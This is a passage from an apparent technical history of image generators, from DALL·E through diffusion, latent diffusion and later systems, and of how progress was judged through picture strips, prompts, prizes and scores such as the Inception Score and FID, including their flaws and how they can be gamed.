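The second project, DALL·E, generated pictures much as a language model generates text. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues built it in two stages (*Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, 2021). They first trained a compressor that turns a 256×256-pixel picture into a 32×32 grid of tokens, each one of 8,192 possible codes, and can turn the grid back into a picture. This shortens the sequence by a factor of 192 but loses fine detail such as fur and small writing. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on 250 million captioned pictures. It reads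 the caption as up to 256 text tokens and predicts the 1,024 image tokens one after another, each from the caption and the preceding image tokens. Models that build their output this way are called autoregressive.

DALL·E had 12 billion parameters, and with no special training for the task it could draw a tapir made of accordion or a hedgehog in a Christmas sweater walking a dog, though not reliably. On captions from COCO, panels of five people judged its picture more realistic than that of a recent GAN 90 per cent of the time. Selection with CLIP contributed to this result. DALL·E drew 512 pictures for each caption, and Ramesh and colleagues kept the one CLIP scored highest, so the published pictures were better than its typical output.

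### Diffusion models that take prompts

OpenAI's next system, GLIDE (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021), replaced the tokens with diffusion. A 3.5-billion-parameter diffusion model generates images at 64 by 64 pixels, and a second diffusion model enlarges them to 256 by 256. A transformer encodes the prompt and passes its output to layers throughout the diffusion network.

Nichol and colleagues tried two ways of steering pictures towards the prompt. One replaced the classifier with CLIP and adjusted the pixels to raise CLIP's score for the caption. The other was classifier-free guidance, with an empty caption in place of the missing label. CLIP guidance did better when CLIP measured the match between picture and caption, but human judges found the classifier-free pictures both more realistic and closer to the prompt. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was producing pictures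 that scored well because of quirks in CLIP, a danger Ho and Salimans had raised.

Judges also preferred GLIDE to DALL·E, 87 per cent of the time for realism and 69 per cent for the match with the caption, even though only DALL·E's pictures had been selected using CLIP. GLIDE was the smaller model and took roughly the same amount of computing to train. Part of its lead came from DALL·E's blurry compressor. When Nichol and colleagues passed GLIDE's pictures through the same compressor, judges preferred them for realism 66 per cent of the time, down from 87. GLIDE still failed on odd requests, such as a car with triangular wheels or a mouse hunting a lion, and took 15 seconds to make a picture on an A100.

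DALL·E 2 followed in April 2022. Despite the name, it has more in common with GLIDE than with the first DALL·E. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, split the job into stages:

1. A network called the prior turns the caption into a CLIP image embedding, the list of numbers that CLIP might assign to a suitable picture.
2. A diffusion model, adapted from GLIDE, draws a picture of 64 by 64 pixels from that embedding.
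3. Two more diffusion models enlarge it, first to 256 by 256 and then to 1024 by 1024.

Many pictures can fit one caption, and the prior can produce a different embedding each time. In the researchers' comparison, DALL·E 2's pictures were about as good as GLIDE's but more varied. The prior improved quality modestly. In a test with small models, people preferred the version with a prior 57 per cent of the time for realism and 53 per cent for the match with the caption, though the result for captions is within the margin of error of an even split.

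CLIP embeddings capture what is in a picture better than which property belongs to which object. Ramesh and colleagues kept GLIDE's direct path for the caption in the hope of making up for this weakness, but found that it helped little. Composition, such as putting a red cube on top of a blue one rather than under it, remained a problem.

In May 2022 Google presented Imagen, which Shirvani describes as simpler than DALL·E 2. It uses neither a prior nor CLIP embeddings. T5-XXL, a large language model trained only on text, encodes the prompt, and a chain of diffusion models generates a small image and enlarges it. Text-only training was evidently enough for a language model to encode prompts in a form an image generator could use.

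### Latent diffusion and the home graphics card

GLIDE, DALL·E 2's drawing stages and Imagen all remove noise from pixels. Rombach and colleagues thought this wasteful, because most of the information in a digital picture describes detail too fine to notice, yet the network has to process all of it at every step. Training the strongest pixel-based models took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 graphics card.

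Latent diffusion, the alternative proposed by Rombach and colleagues, first trains an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and restore it. Diffusion then runs entirely on this grid, with the same noise and squared-error penalty as before, and the autoencoder's second network turns the clean grid into a picture in one pass. To keep restored pictures from blurring, they trained the autoencoder partly against a discriminator applied to small patches of the picture, using the central idea of GANs, the method that diffusion displaced.

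The model uses the prompt through cross-attention. It computes a query for each location on the grid, and a key and a value for each word of the prompt, all of them lists of numbers. The better a location's query matches a word's key, the more of that word's value the location receives. A patch that is turning into a sofa can therefore draw mostly on "red sofa" and hardly at all on "black dog".

Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, made latent diffusion available to the public. It compresses a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values each, into a 64 by 64 grid with four values per cell. This reduces the numbers processed at every step of generation by a factor of 48, from 786,432 to 16,384. The network that removes the noise has about 860 million parameters, and CLIP's text encoder, which reads the prompt, has another 123 million. Stored at 16 bits each, these parameters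 take up about 2 gigabytes, compared with the 24 gigabytes that Ramesh and colleagues reported for the first DALL·E. The model's public code repository listed a graphics card with at least 10 gigabytes of memory as a requirement, and many gamers already owned one.

Home use of the model depended not only on compression but also on the developers' decisions to keep it small and let anyone download its parameters. By contrast, OpenAI had released only a 300-million-parameter version of GLIDE, after removing all pictures of people from the training data, and did not release DALL·E 2's parameters.

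### Parti, the exception

Not every new image generator used diffusion. In June 2022, a month after Imagen, Google presented Parti, which is autoregressive, like the first DALL·E. Maerten and Soydaner describe how one transformer reads the prompt, another predicts image tokens in sequence, and a component called ViT-VQGAN turns the tokens into a picture. Some accounts wrongly list Parti as a GAN or a diffusion model, and the "GAN" in ViT-VQGAN may explain some of the confusion. Those letters refer to a discriminator used to train the component that converts between pictures and tokens, much like the one used for Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, while the transformer that predicts the tokens is trained without one.

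Parti, a much larger and better-trained version of the first DALL·E's design, had a slightly better FID than every earlier text-to-image system, including Imagen. Diffusion alone therefore can't explain the improvement from the first DALL·E to the systems of 2022.

| System | Date | How it draws | What reads the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E | January 2021 | Predicts image tokens in sequence | The same transformer that predicts the image |
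| GLIDE | December 2021 | Diffusion on pixels | A transformer trained with the generator |
| DALL·E 2 | April 2022 | Diffusion on pixels | CLIP and a prior |
| Imagen | May 2022 | Diffusion on pixels | T5-XXL, a language model |
| Parti | June 2022 | Predicts image tokens in sequence | A transformer |
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | Diffusion on a compressed grid | CLIP's text encoder |

### Leading systems since 2022

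Later developers also turned noise into pictures, but by a different method. Shirvani's history covers flow matching and rectified flows, in which a network learns the direction from noise to picture. In the simplest version, training mixes noise and picture along a straight line. Straighter paths need fewer steps, so generation is faster, and training stays stable.

Meanwhile, researchers began to combine autoregressive prediction with diffusion, as *Autoregressive Models in Vision* (2024) describes. The paper also covers Fluid, a system that fills in an image's tokens in random order. Because Fluid uses continuous numbers for the tokens, it avoids the rounding done by DALL·E's compressor, which matched each piece of an image to the nearest of a few thousand codes.

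In March 2025 OpenAI moved ChatGPT's image generation from DALL·E 3, a separate diffusion model, to GPT-4o, the language model already handling the conversation. Google did much the same with its Gemini models that year. Such a model can use everything earlier in the chat, including uploaded pictures, whereas DALL·E 3 received only a written prompt. OpenAI described the feature as autoregressive in its safety document, so in that respect the company had returned to the approach of its first DALL·E.

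OpenAI disclosed little more than that. It published no parameter count, no inventory of training data and no full account of how the model gets from tokens to pixels. One sample picture at the launch showed a whiteboard diagram of a transformer feeding a diffusion stage, which outsiders took as a hint. OpenAI had already become more secretive by 2023, when its paper on DALL·E 3 described training the model on longer, machine-written captions but left out how the company built and trained it. The earlier papers on DALL·E and GLIDE had given parameter counts, layer sizes and the length of training. Without such details, people outside the company can test whether a new model draws better, but they can't work out how much of a gain came from the design and how much from more data or computing.

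Some Chinese developers have been more open. Alibaba's 2025 technical report on the first Qwen-Image describes a diffusion transformer with 20 billion parameters and a separate model, able to process both text and images, that reads the prompt. Anyone can download the parameters, but Alibaba did not release the training images.

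## Picture strips, websites and prizes as public evidence

Most people learned about image generators from pictures and news stories rather than technical papers. Mathpix's *Generative Adversarial Networks*, an introduction for programmers, points out that often only the most visual advances in AI reach the mainstream media. Rows of generated faces, each more lifelike than the last, were among the best-known pictures.

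### Rows of faces and of ImageNet classes

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) examined how criminals, governments and propagandists might misuse AI over the following five years. To show how fast the technology was improving, they printed a graph of rising ImageNet accuracy and a row of four generated faces from papers published in 2014, 2015, 2016 and 2017. The faces progress from a crude grey image to one that could pass for a publicity photograph.

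They found the faces even more striking than the graph, and wrote that AI could now make pictures nearly indistinguishable from photographs. They expected people to use such pictures to impersonate others online or sway public opinion. SecureWorld, a cybersecurity news site, reprinted the row of faces and called it an amazing progression. Paste's *10 Harrowing Examples from a New Report* listed the claim first and dropped "nearly" from the heading. Karras and colleagues, who had made the last face, had been more cautious about its realism.

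On 15 January 2019 Goodfellow posted a longer row of generated faces on Twitter, with the caption "4.5 years of GAN progress on face generation" and links to five papers. Brundage and colleagues had used four of them, and the fifth introduced StyleGAN. FloydHub, a company that rented out computing for deep learning, opened its guide to GANs with the post and guessed that even Goodfellow had not expected such fast progress.

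Goodfellow also posted a strip covering two years of progress on ImageNet classes, such as dogs and butterflies. *Open Questions about Generative Adversarial Networks* (Odena, 2019) opened with a similar strip of images from four systems, from Odena's own 2016 system to BigGAN in 2018. Odena wrote that practical improvements were arriving almost too fast to keep up with, but that there had been less progress by other measures. For example, researchers still disagreed widely about how to evaluate GANs.

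The strips led the blogger Adrian Colyer to read the BigGAN paper in 2019 to find out what was behind the stunning rate of progress. Colyer thought BigGAN's dogs looked very good, but the butterfly wasn't quite right and the lettuce in a burger turned into melted cheese. Colyer guessed that GANs were nearing the top of an S-curve, where fast progress levels off, and might need a new idea to go further.

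### Ngo's argument

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, used visual examples to make a more general argument. Ngo (2023), in *Visualizing the deep learning revolution*, combined image generation with examples from games, language and science to support three claims:

1. AI had improved so dramatically in a decade that it was becoming hard to name tasks beyond its reach.
2. Most of the improvement came from scaling up simple algorithms, not from a deeper theoretical understanding.
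3. Most experts failed to predict such fast progress, and those who did predict it often also warned that artificial general intelligence could threaten humanity's survival.

Pictures are good evidence that image generators improved enormously. Readers can see without a score that the generated faces of 2018 are more realistic than those of 2014. Pictures are weaker evidence about whether the improvement came in jumps, what caused it, and who expected it.

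### What else changed between the pictures

The five face papers differed in more than the quality of their results.

| Paper | Months since the previous paper | Training photographs | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| First GAN (June 2014) | – | Toronto Face Database, in grey | Introduce the method |
| DCGAN (November 2015) | 17 | Faces found by searching the web for people's names | Train convolutional GANs stably |
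| Coupled GANs (June 2016) | 7 | Celebrity photographs | Make matching pairs of pictures |
| Progressive growing (October 2017) | 16 | A sharper set of celebrity photographs | Make larger pictures |
| StyleGAN (December 2018) | 14 | A new set of faces from the photo site Flickr | Give users more control |

The middle face comes from *Coupled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Liu and Tuzel, 2016). Liu and Tuzel wanted a system that could produce a face with and without some attribute, such as blond hair, a smile or glasses, after training on photographs that did not come in such pairs. In the strip, their work looks like one more step towards realism, though more realistic portraits were not their main aim.

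The training photographs changed too, and a generator cannot learn detail that its photographs lack. Karras and colleagues found that nearly all the public collections in earlier GAN research had pictures between 32 and 480 pixels wide, so they made their own set at 1024 pixels. They also noticed that their generator copied the blur and jagged edges in an older set. The first face in the strip is 48 pixels wide and the last two are 1024, so each of the last two has about 455 times as many pixels as the first. Some of that gain came from better photographs and some from better networks, but the strip doesn't show how much came from each.

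Researchers also chose their published pictures in different ways. Goodfellow and colleagues described theirs in 2014 as "fair random draws, not cherry-picked". The large faces in the 2017 paper were selected examples. For StyleGAN, Karras and colleagues published an uncurated set, but they used a version of the truncation trick to avoid the most unusual faces. They calculated their FID scores without it, so the scores and the pictures are based on slightly different output. Whoever assembles a strip then selects again by taking one face from each paper.

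Showing only selected pictures can hide how reliable a generator is. Suppose one generator makes a convincing face once in 100 attempts and another does so 90 times in 100. Someone who looks through 500 pictures from the worse generator has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one convincing face (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993). The two generators could then look equally good in a picture strip.

The ImageNet strip has similar problems. Its earliest pictures come from *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (Odena, Olah and Shlens, 2016), which says the classes shown were "selected to highlight the success of the model". But the strip may also understate progress, because the 2016 system used 100 separate networks, each trained on only ten classes, while BigGAN used one network for all 1,000.

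### No scale on the axis

Readers can use the ImageNet graph in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* to compare how many percentage points accuracy rose each year. The row of faces beside it has dates but no measure of quality, and without a rate of improvement to compare, a picture strip alone can't establish a capability jump. The even spacing of the faces is also misleading, since the gaps between Goodfellow's five papers range from 7 to 17 months.

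Some of the papers include numbers. Brock and colleagues reported that BigGAN raised the best Inception Score from 52.5 to 166.5, and Colyer gives the score of real photographs as 233. Synced's *BigGAN* (2018) reported researchers' excitement about the new pictures and quoted a post by Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind, the company behind BigGAN. In the post, Vinyals asked whether these were the best GAN pictures yet and cited the gain of more than 100 points.

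The last step in the face strip looks small because both faces could pass for photographs at a glance. But when Karras and colleagues trained both designs on the Flickr faces, FID (lower is better) fell from 8.04 with the 2017 design to 4.40 with StyleGAN. About three quarters of this improvement came from longer training, a different training penalty and other adjustments, and the rest came from the new generator design.

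Ngo's claim that scale was the main cause doesn't fit the step to StyleGAN well. StyleGAN had 26.2 million parameters, only 13 per cent more than its predecessor's 23.1 million, and used the same number of graphics cards, though for longer. The claim fits BigGAN much better, because much of that model's gain came from scale. Neither strip can establish the cause, which would require experiments that change only the size of a model.

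A picture strip also can't show whether experts were surprised, because it is put together afterwards. In 2017 Karras and colleagues wrote that convincing faces might be within reach, so the people closest to the work had some idea of what was coming. A fair test of surprise needs predictions written down in advance.

### Faces as a favourable subject

Faces were an easy subject for GANs, so generated faces make general progress look faster than it was. In 2019, Odena still found the best generated faces substantially more convincing than the best generated ImageNet pictures.

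Brundage and colleagues themselves warned more broadly that rapid progress on the tasks researchers study most may mean less than it seems to, because researchers often choose those tasks for being tractable. They added that much of AI, including most of robotics, had changed far less over the same decade.

### Differences that a score can miss

Despite these faults, pictures can show improvements that a score does not. While developing progressive growing, Karras and colleagues used a score called MS-SSIM, which measures how similar generated pictures are to one another. It was 0.2854 for their starting system and 0.2828 for the finished one, almost no change. Yet they thought the finished system's faces were significantly better, and readers could check this in the published examples. MS-SSIM did not reflect the improvement because it measures variety and does not compare the generated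 faces with real ones. A second score, which does make that comparison, fell from 9.28 to 2.96. Lower is better for both scores.

A picture can also show what has gone wrong. Colyer could see lettuce turning into cheese in BigGAN's output, a fault that an average score would not have revealed. But viewers need many pictures to know whether such a fault is common, and Karras and colleagues described looking through large numbers of them as tedious, difficult and subjective.

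### An otter on a plane

Using the same prompt for every picture removes some of the problems with strips. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, first typed "otter on a plane using wifi" into an image generator while on a flight. He has given generators the same prompt ever since, and in 2025 he published the results in his newsletter, One Useful Thing.

Mollick used successive versions of Midjourney for the main series. At the start of 2022 it produced melted fur. By the end of that year it produced a recognisable otter, but with too many fingers and a strange keyboard. In 2023 the otter looked like a photograph, but the keyboard and the plane's windows were still wrong. Lighting and positioning improved in 2024, and by 2025 Mollick considered the realism excellent.

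The subject never changes in this series, and all the pictures come from one company's product. Mollick states that he took the best of the first four pictures each time. Disclosing this is much better than leaving the selection method unknown, but the selection still affects the apparent trend. If a generator draws a good otter 10 per cent of the time, at least one of four attempts will be good 34 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). If its success rate rises to 30 per cent, that chance rises to 76 per cent. So the best of four can go from usually bad to usually good while most individual pictures are still bad. Luck also affects the results, because there is only one set of four per version.

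A fixed prompt also tests very little, and its wording can be ambiguous. When Mollick asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draw the scene by writing code in TikZ, a language for scientific diagrams, it put the otter on the plane's wing. That is a reasonable reading of "on a plane", though not what Mollick meant. The earlier pictures had matched the prompt but were not quite what he wanted, because they all showed river otters and his daughter's favourite animal is the sea otter.

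Once generators can draw a prompt well, it no longer distinguishes between them. Mollick turned to harder requests, such as an otter whose laptop screen shows an image generator drawing an otter on a plane. A newer model that combined language and images managed this on his first attempt. It could also follow corrections, such as changing the species or adding a mohawk. These are real gains in following prompts, but the results aren't directly comparable with the 2022 pictures because the request has changed. A famous prompt may also become easier over time because examples of it enter the training data. Mollick's original thread went viral, so later training data could include captioned pictures of otters on planes.

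### An auction, a website, two releases and a prize

On 25 October 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that the French art group Obvious had made with a GAN and signed with part of the GAN's training formula. It sold for $432,500, more than 40 times the top estimate of $10,000. The price is poor evidence of technical progress because buyers were paying for novelty, and perhaps for a place in art history. The portrait is smudged and looks unfinished, and Karras and colleagues had published far more realistic faces a year earlier.

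The software engineer Phillip Wang put the website This Person Does Not Exist online in February 2019. It showed visitors a new StyleGAN face each time they reloaded the page. Wang didn't have to train a generator, because Karras and colleagues had released their code and trained networks. Visitors could keep loading faces and find the failures for themselves, which they couldn't do with a picture strip.

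News outlets soon covered possible uses of such faces. *BLADERUNNER* (2022), a paper on countering fake StyleGAN profiles, cites a CNN story about generated faces from 28 February 2019 and an Associated Press report from that June, in which experts said that a spy had used a generated face to connect with targets. In July, *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) described generated faces as almost indistinguishable from photographs and discussed how researchers should release such work. Because a face that looks real on its own may still look odd beside a photograph, *A Study of the Human Perception of Synthetic Faces* (2021) tested viewers in controlled experiments.

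In 2022 the timing of public access made progress look more sudden than it was. OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 on 6 April but admitted only a limited group of users and put everyone else on a waiting list. For months, most people saw only pictures that the company or its early users had chosen to share. OpenAI began inviting a million people from the list in July. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion's parameters to the public on 22 August, and OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to everyone on 28 September. Millions of people could therefore try a good image generator for the first time within a few weeks, though researchers had been improving the methods for years.

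*Text-to-Image Generation and the Path to Truly Open AI* compared the effect of wider access to image generators on artists with that of ready-mixed paint in tubes, and predicted that artists who use AI would largely replace those who don't. That prediction depends on convenience and cost as well as picture quality.

In 2022, the Colorado State Fair gave its digital art prize to *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which Jason M. Allen had made with Midjourney. The judges said afterwards that they had not known Midjourney was an AI program, but would have given Allen the prize anyway. They were choosing the best entry in a local competition, not testing whether generated pictures could pass for human work. Allen later told the US Copyright Office that he had entered prompts and revisions at least 624 times before he had a version to edit in Photoshop, so the winning picture reflects his persistence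 and taste as well as Midjourney's ability.

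## Automatic scores for realism and variety

An automatic score provides a numerical scale, which a strip of sample pictures lacks. A program generates tens of thousands of pictures and computes one number from the whole set, so nobody can pick only the best ones. However, it is hard to know what the number measures.

### Likelihood

The first GAN scores estimated likelihood, the probability that a generator gives to real pictures outside its training data. A GAN cannot compute this probability, so Goodfellow and colleagues used a Parzen window estimate, which places a small hump of probability around each generated picture. A year later, *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks* (2015) still described this method as the best available for such models.

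*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) showed that the score could rank a crude model above real data. On handwritten digits, the GAN had scored 225 and real digits scored 243, but a simple model built with k-means, which sorts pictures into groups and averages each group, scored 313.

An exact likelihood would not have solved the problem, because likelihood and visual quality can come apart in both directions. Suppose a generator gives real pictures an excellent probability *p*, and someone replaces 99 per cent of its output with random dots, which have probability *q*. The new log-likelihood is

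ln(0.01*p* + 0.99*q*) ≥ ln *p* − ln 100

If a model is changed so that 99 of every 100 pictures it makes are noise, its log-likelihood falls by at most ln 100, or about 4.6. That hardly changes the score, since the log-likelihoods of two models can differ by thousands even for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Conversely, a model that reproduces its training photographs with imperceptible changes makes perfect pictures but assigns very low probability to new photographs.

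Theis and colleagues also cast doubt on the usual check for copying, which shows the nearest training picture beside each generated one. They shifted the frame of small photographs by a pixel or two at a time and found that two pixels could be enough to make a different training picture the nearest, so a program that returned slightly shifted copies would pass.

### The Inception Score

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, gave up on likelihood and used an image classifier instead. They ran every generated picture through Inception, a network trained to label ImageNet photographs. They wanted the classifier to be confident about each picture, which suggests a clear object, and its labels to vary widely across the whole set. The Inception Score combines the two:

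IS = exp( E[ KL( *p*(*y*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*y*) ) ] )

Here *p*(*y*|*x*) is the list of label probabilities for one picture, *p*(*y*) is the average list over all pictures, and E is again an average over pictures. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the first list differs from the second. It is the sum over labels of *p*(*y*|*x*) · ln[*p*(*y*|*x*) / *p*(*y*)].

Suppose the classifier has two labels, "cat" and "dog". If it labels half the pictures "cat" and half "dog", each with certainty, the divergence is ln 2 for every picture and the score is 2. If it labels every picture "dog" with certainty, each list equals the average list, so the divergence is zero and the score is 1. The score is also 1 if the pictures are so blurred that the classifier always splits its probability evenly. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, the score runs from 1 to 1,000.

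Salimans and colleagues found that the score agreed well with human opinion on small photographs. Online workers told real pictures from generated ones with 78.7 per cent accuracy, which fell to 71.4 per cent when the generated pictures were limited to the 1 per cent with the best scores. The researchers recommended the score only as a rough guide and warned against training a generator to raise it.

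The Inception Score doesn't compare generated pictures with real ones or reward variety within a class. A program could memorise one unmistakable photograph for each of the 1,000 classes and return them in turn. If the classifier were certain of every label, each picture's divergence would be ln 1,000 and the program would get the maximum score of 1,000. Real ImageNet photographs, many of them cluttered or ambiguous, score about 232.

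Images can get a high Inception Score without being recognisable. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, started with random dots and repeatedly adjusted them to raise the classifier's confidence in one label after another. The resulting images scored 986. Adjusting a GAN's output in the same way raised its score to 900 without making it look more natural. They also scored one set of real photographs with two versions of the classifier that were almost equally accurate, and the results differed by 11.5 per cent. Differences of that size could account for many of the advances researchers were reporting.

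### The Fréchet Inception Distance

The lack of any comparison with real pictures led Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, to propose the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It uses the same classifier but ignores the labels. Just before it chooses a label, Inception describes each picture with 2,048 numbers, called features. FID summarises the features of the real pictures by their mean, μ_r, and their covariance, Σ_r, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. It does the same for the generated pictures and measures the distance between the two summaries:

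FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ )

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the real pictures, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 in the generated ones, FID is (0 − 1)² + (1 − 2)² = 2. A generator that returned the same average picture every time would match the real mean but have no spread, so it would score 1 instead of a perfect 0. FID therefore penalises lost variety as well as poor realism.

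Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs with random noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls or specks, and by mixing ImageNet pictures into a set of faces. In all six tests, FID rose steadily with the amount of damage or the share of ImageNet pictures.

But two sets of pictures can have the same mean and spread and still differ. Suppose half of the real pictures have a feature value of −1 and half have +1, so that the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A generator whose output follows a bell curve with that mean and standard deviation gets a perfect FID, although most of its pictures fall between −1 and +1, where there are no real ones. A middling FID also doesn't show whether a generator lacks realism or variety.

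### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure realism and variety separately. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of the real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that fall within the range of the generated ones. The usual way to estimate each range is to draw a ball around each picture's features, just large enough to reach its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the same set, and combine all the balls. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) describes and criticises this method.

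With *k* = 1, four real pictures with a single feature, at 0, 1, 2 and 3, have balls that together cover everything from −1 to 4. A generator that produces three near-identical pictures at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 gets a precision of 1, because all three are in this range. Its recall is 0, because its own balls are tiny and contain no real picture, so the two scores fairly reflect its realism and lack of variety.

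If the generator adds one absurd picture at 9, precision falls to 0.75, as it should. But recall jumps from 0 to 0.75, because the absurd picture's nearest neighbour is 8.3 away, so its ball stretches from 0.7 to 17.3 and contains three of the four real pictures.

Oversized balls also inflate precision on real images. Vashist and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to copies of 5,000 photographs, and precision stayed at 1.00 throughout, although the damage was visible. Precision also depends on *k*. For one recent generator, changing *k* from 1 to 3 raised precision from 0.52 to 0.78, so precision figures from different papers are comparable only if the settings match.

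### The record on ImageNet

Changing the dataset or image size can change a score even if the generator stays the same, so a fair history has to hold both fixed. At 128 by 128 pixels, BigGAN made the most striking improvement. In February 2018, the best GAN on ImageNet had an Inception Score of 36.8 and an FID of 27.6. By May, SAGAN had reached 52.5 and 18.7. The first version of the BigGAN paper reported 166.3 and 9.6 in September.

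Whether BigGAN was a capability jump over SAGAN depends on the score. The best Inception Score had been rising by about 13 per cent a month, and it rose by about 33 per cent a month from SAGAN to BigGAN. FID's trend barely changed, from a fall of about 12 per cent a month to one of about 15 per cent. Much of the difference comes from the truncation trick, which gives up variety for realism. Without it, BigGAN's Inception Score was 98.8, a rise of only about 17 per cent a month. These comparisons rest on one earlier interval of three months, so they can't establish a long-term trend. They do suggest that much of the well-known tripling of the Inception Score came from a setting that favoured that score.

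The arrival of diffusion is even less visible in the scores at this size. The GAN LOGAN reached an FID of about 3.4 in December 2019, and Dhariwal and Nichol's guided diffusion model reached 2.97 in May 2021. By this measure, diffusion overtook GANs by a small margin after a year and a half of slow progress.

More recent work mostly uses pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. The later figures below come from *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* by Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), who generated 50,000 pictures with each system and scored them all the same way.

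| System | Date | FID, 256 × 256 | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep (GAN) | 2019 | 6.95 | Dhariwal and Nichol |
| Guided diffusion | 2021 | 4.59 | Dhariwal and Nichol |
| StyleGAN-XL (GAN) | February 2022 | 2.30 | Its developers |
| DiT-XL/2 (diffusion) | December 2022 | 2.27 | Its developers |
| MAR-H (autoregressive, with diffusion) | 2024 | 1.56 | Yang and colleagues |
| RAE-XL (diffusion) | 2025 | 1.16 | Yang and colleagues |
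| pMF-H, trained further to lower its FID | 2026 | 0.72 | Yang and colleagues |
| Real photographs not used in training | – | 1.68 | Yang and colleagues |

The best FID fell fastest between May 2021 and February 2022, when it halved to 2.30 in nine months. The next halving, to 1.16, took more than three and a half years. A GAN completed the first halving, so the move to diffusion was not the only cause of the rapid improvement.

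### The record on COCO

The usual test for systems that take prompts is to generate pictures from captions in the COCO collection and compare them with COCO's photographs. The systems in this table were not trained on COCO, and all scores are for 256×256-pixel pictures.

| System | Date | FID on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E | January 2021 | About 28 |
| GLIDE | December 2021 | 12.24 |
| DALL·E 2 | April 2022 | 10.39 |
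| Imagen | May 2022 | 7.27 |
| Parti | June 2022 | 7.23 |

The distance fell by more than half between DALL·E and GLIDE, before most of the public had heard of either. DALL·E 2, which made image generation famous, improved on GLIDE by only 15 per cent. Imagen, a month later, brought a percentage drop twice as large, and Parti's lead over Imagen is negligible. Progress over these 17 months was fast, but the score shows no special leap with DALL·E 2 in April 2022.

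FID on COCO may be a poor guide to what people noticed in spring 2022. XMC-GAN, a GAN trained on COCO's own photographs, had scored 9.33 in January 2021, better than DALL·E 2 did more than a year later. FID on COCO measures how closely a model's pictures resemble COCO's, and XMC-GAN had learned to produce pictures like those. It doesn't measure whether a model can draw things that appear nowhere in COCO, as DALL·E 2 could, or whether each picture matches its caption.

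*Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) reports that spending more computation on each picture makes it visibly sharper but worsens FID on COCO. The paper links this to how widely the reference photographs are scattered in feature space. FID can worsen as pictures improve when the photographs are widely scattered, and its trends tend to be more sensible when they are tightly grouped.

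### Scores better than real photographs

Several generators now have a better (lower) FID on ImageNet than real photographs do. Yang and colleagues scored 50,000 real photographs against ImageNet's training set and got an FID of 1.68. The score isn't zero because the two sets contain different photographs. MAR-H had already scored below 1.68 in 2024.

People can still see a difference between generated pictures and real photographs. Yang and colleagues showed 17 participants pairs of three-by-three grids, one of generated pictures and one of real photographs of the same class, and asked which looked better. They collected 2,929 votes, including some on comparisons between generators. Even the most successful generator lost to the real photographs.

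A comparison with the sampling experiment of Vashist and colleagues helps to explain how a generator can beat reality. They scored random samples of the training photographs themselves:

| Real training photographs in the sample | FID |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.13 |
| 30,000 | 1.37 |
| 50,000 | 0.85 |

Picture quality is identical in every row, so the fivefold improvement comes entirely from the larger sample. The score is almost exactly inversely proportional to sample size, since the product of the two is between 41,000 and 43,000 in every row. Generated pictures also score better with a larger sample. The pMF-H model that scored 0.72 with 50,000 pictures scored 0.39 when Vashist and colleagues used 100,000.

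The last row also shows that copying can earn a good score. A program that returned 50,000 stored training photographs would score about 0.85, far better than 50,000 genuinely new photographs at 1.68. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) notes that both FID and the Inception Score give very good scores to a model that memorises a small sample. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) reports that published pictures from two generators with impressive scores included cars recognised by chance from the training set, where those photographs appeared several times with slight variations.

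Developers have also spent years choosing designs and settings by their FID, and Yang and colleagues went further by training generators to lower the score directly. Computing FID takes tens of thousands of pictures, far more than fit in one training step, so they kept running averages of the features of recent pictures and corrected the generator using only the newest batch. This lowered a small generator's FID from 3.31 to 0.81 and improved its pictures. When they trained the same generator on features from SigLIP, a newer network that learned from pictures and text, its FID rose to 7.71, but its objects were better formed than in the low-FID version.

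A model optimized much more strongly for the Inception-based scores, as a stress test, reached an Inception Score of 660, nearly three times that of real photographs, and an FID of 2.09, which would have been a record in 2022. But its pictures had obvious flaws and unnatural colours.

### Other faults in FID

Inception accepts pictures of one fixed size, so every picture has to be resized before scoring. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, compared the resizing routines in common software libraries. Several left jagged edges when they shrank a picture, and changing the routine alone changed the FID. Two laboratories using different routines could therefore report different scores for the same generator.

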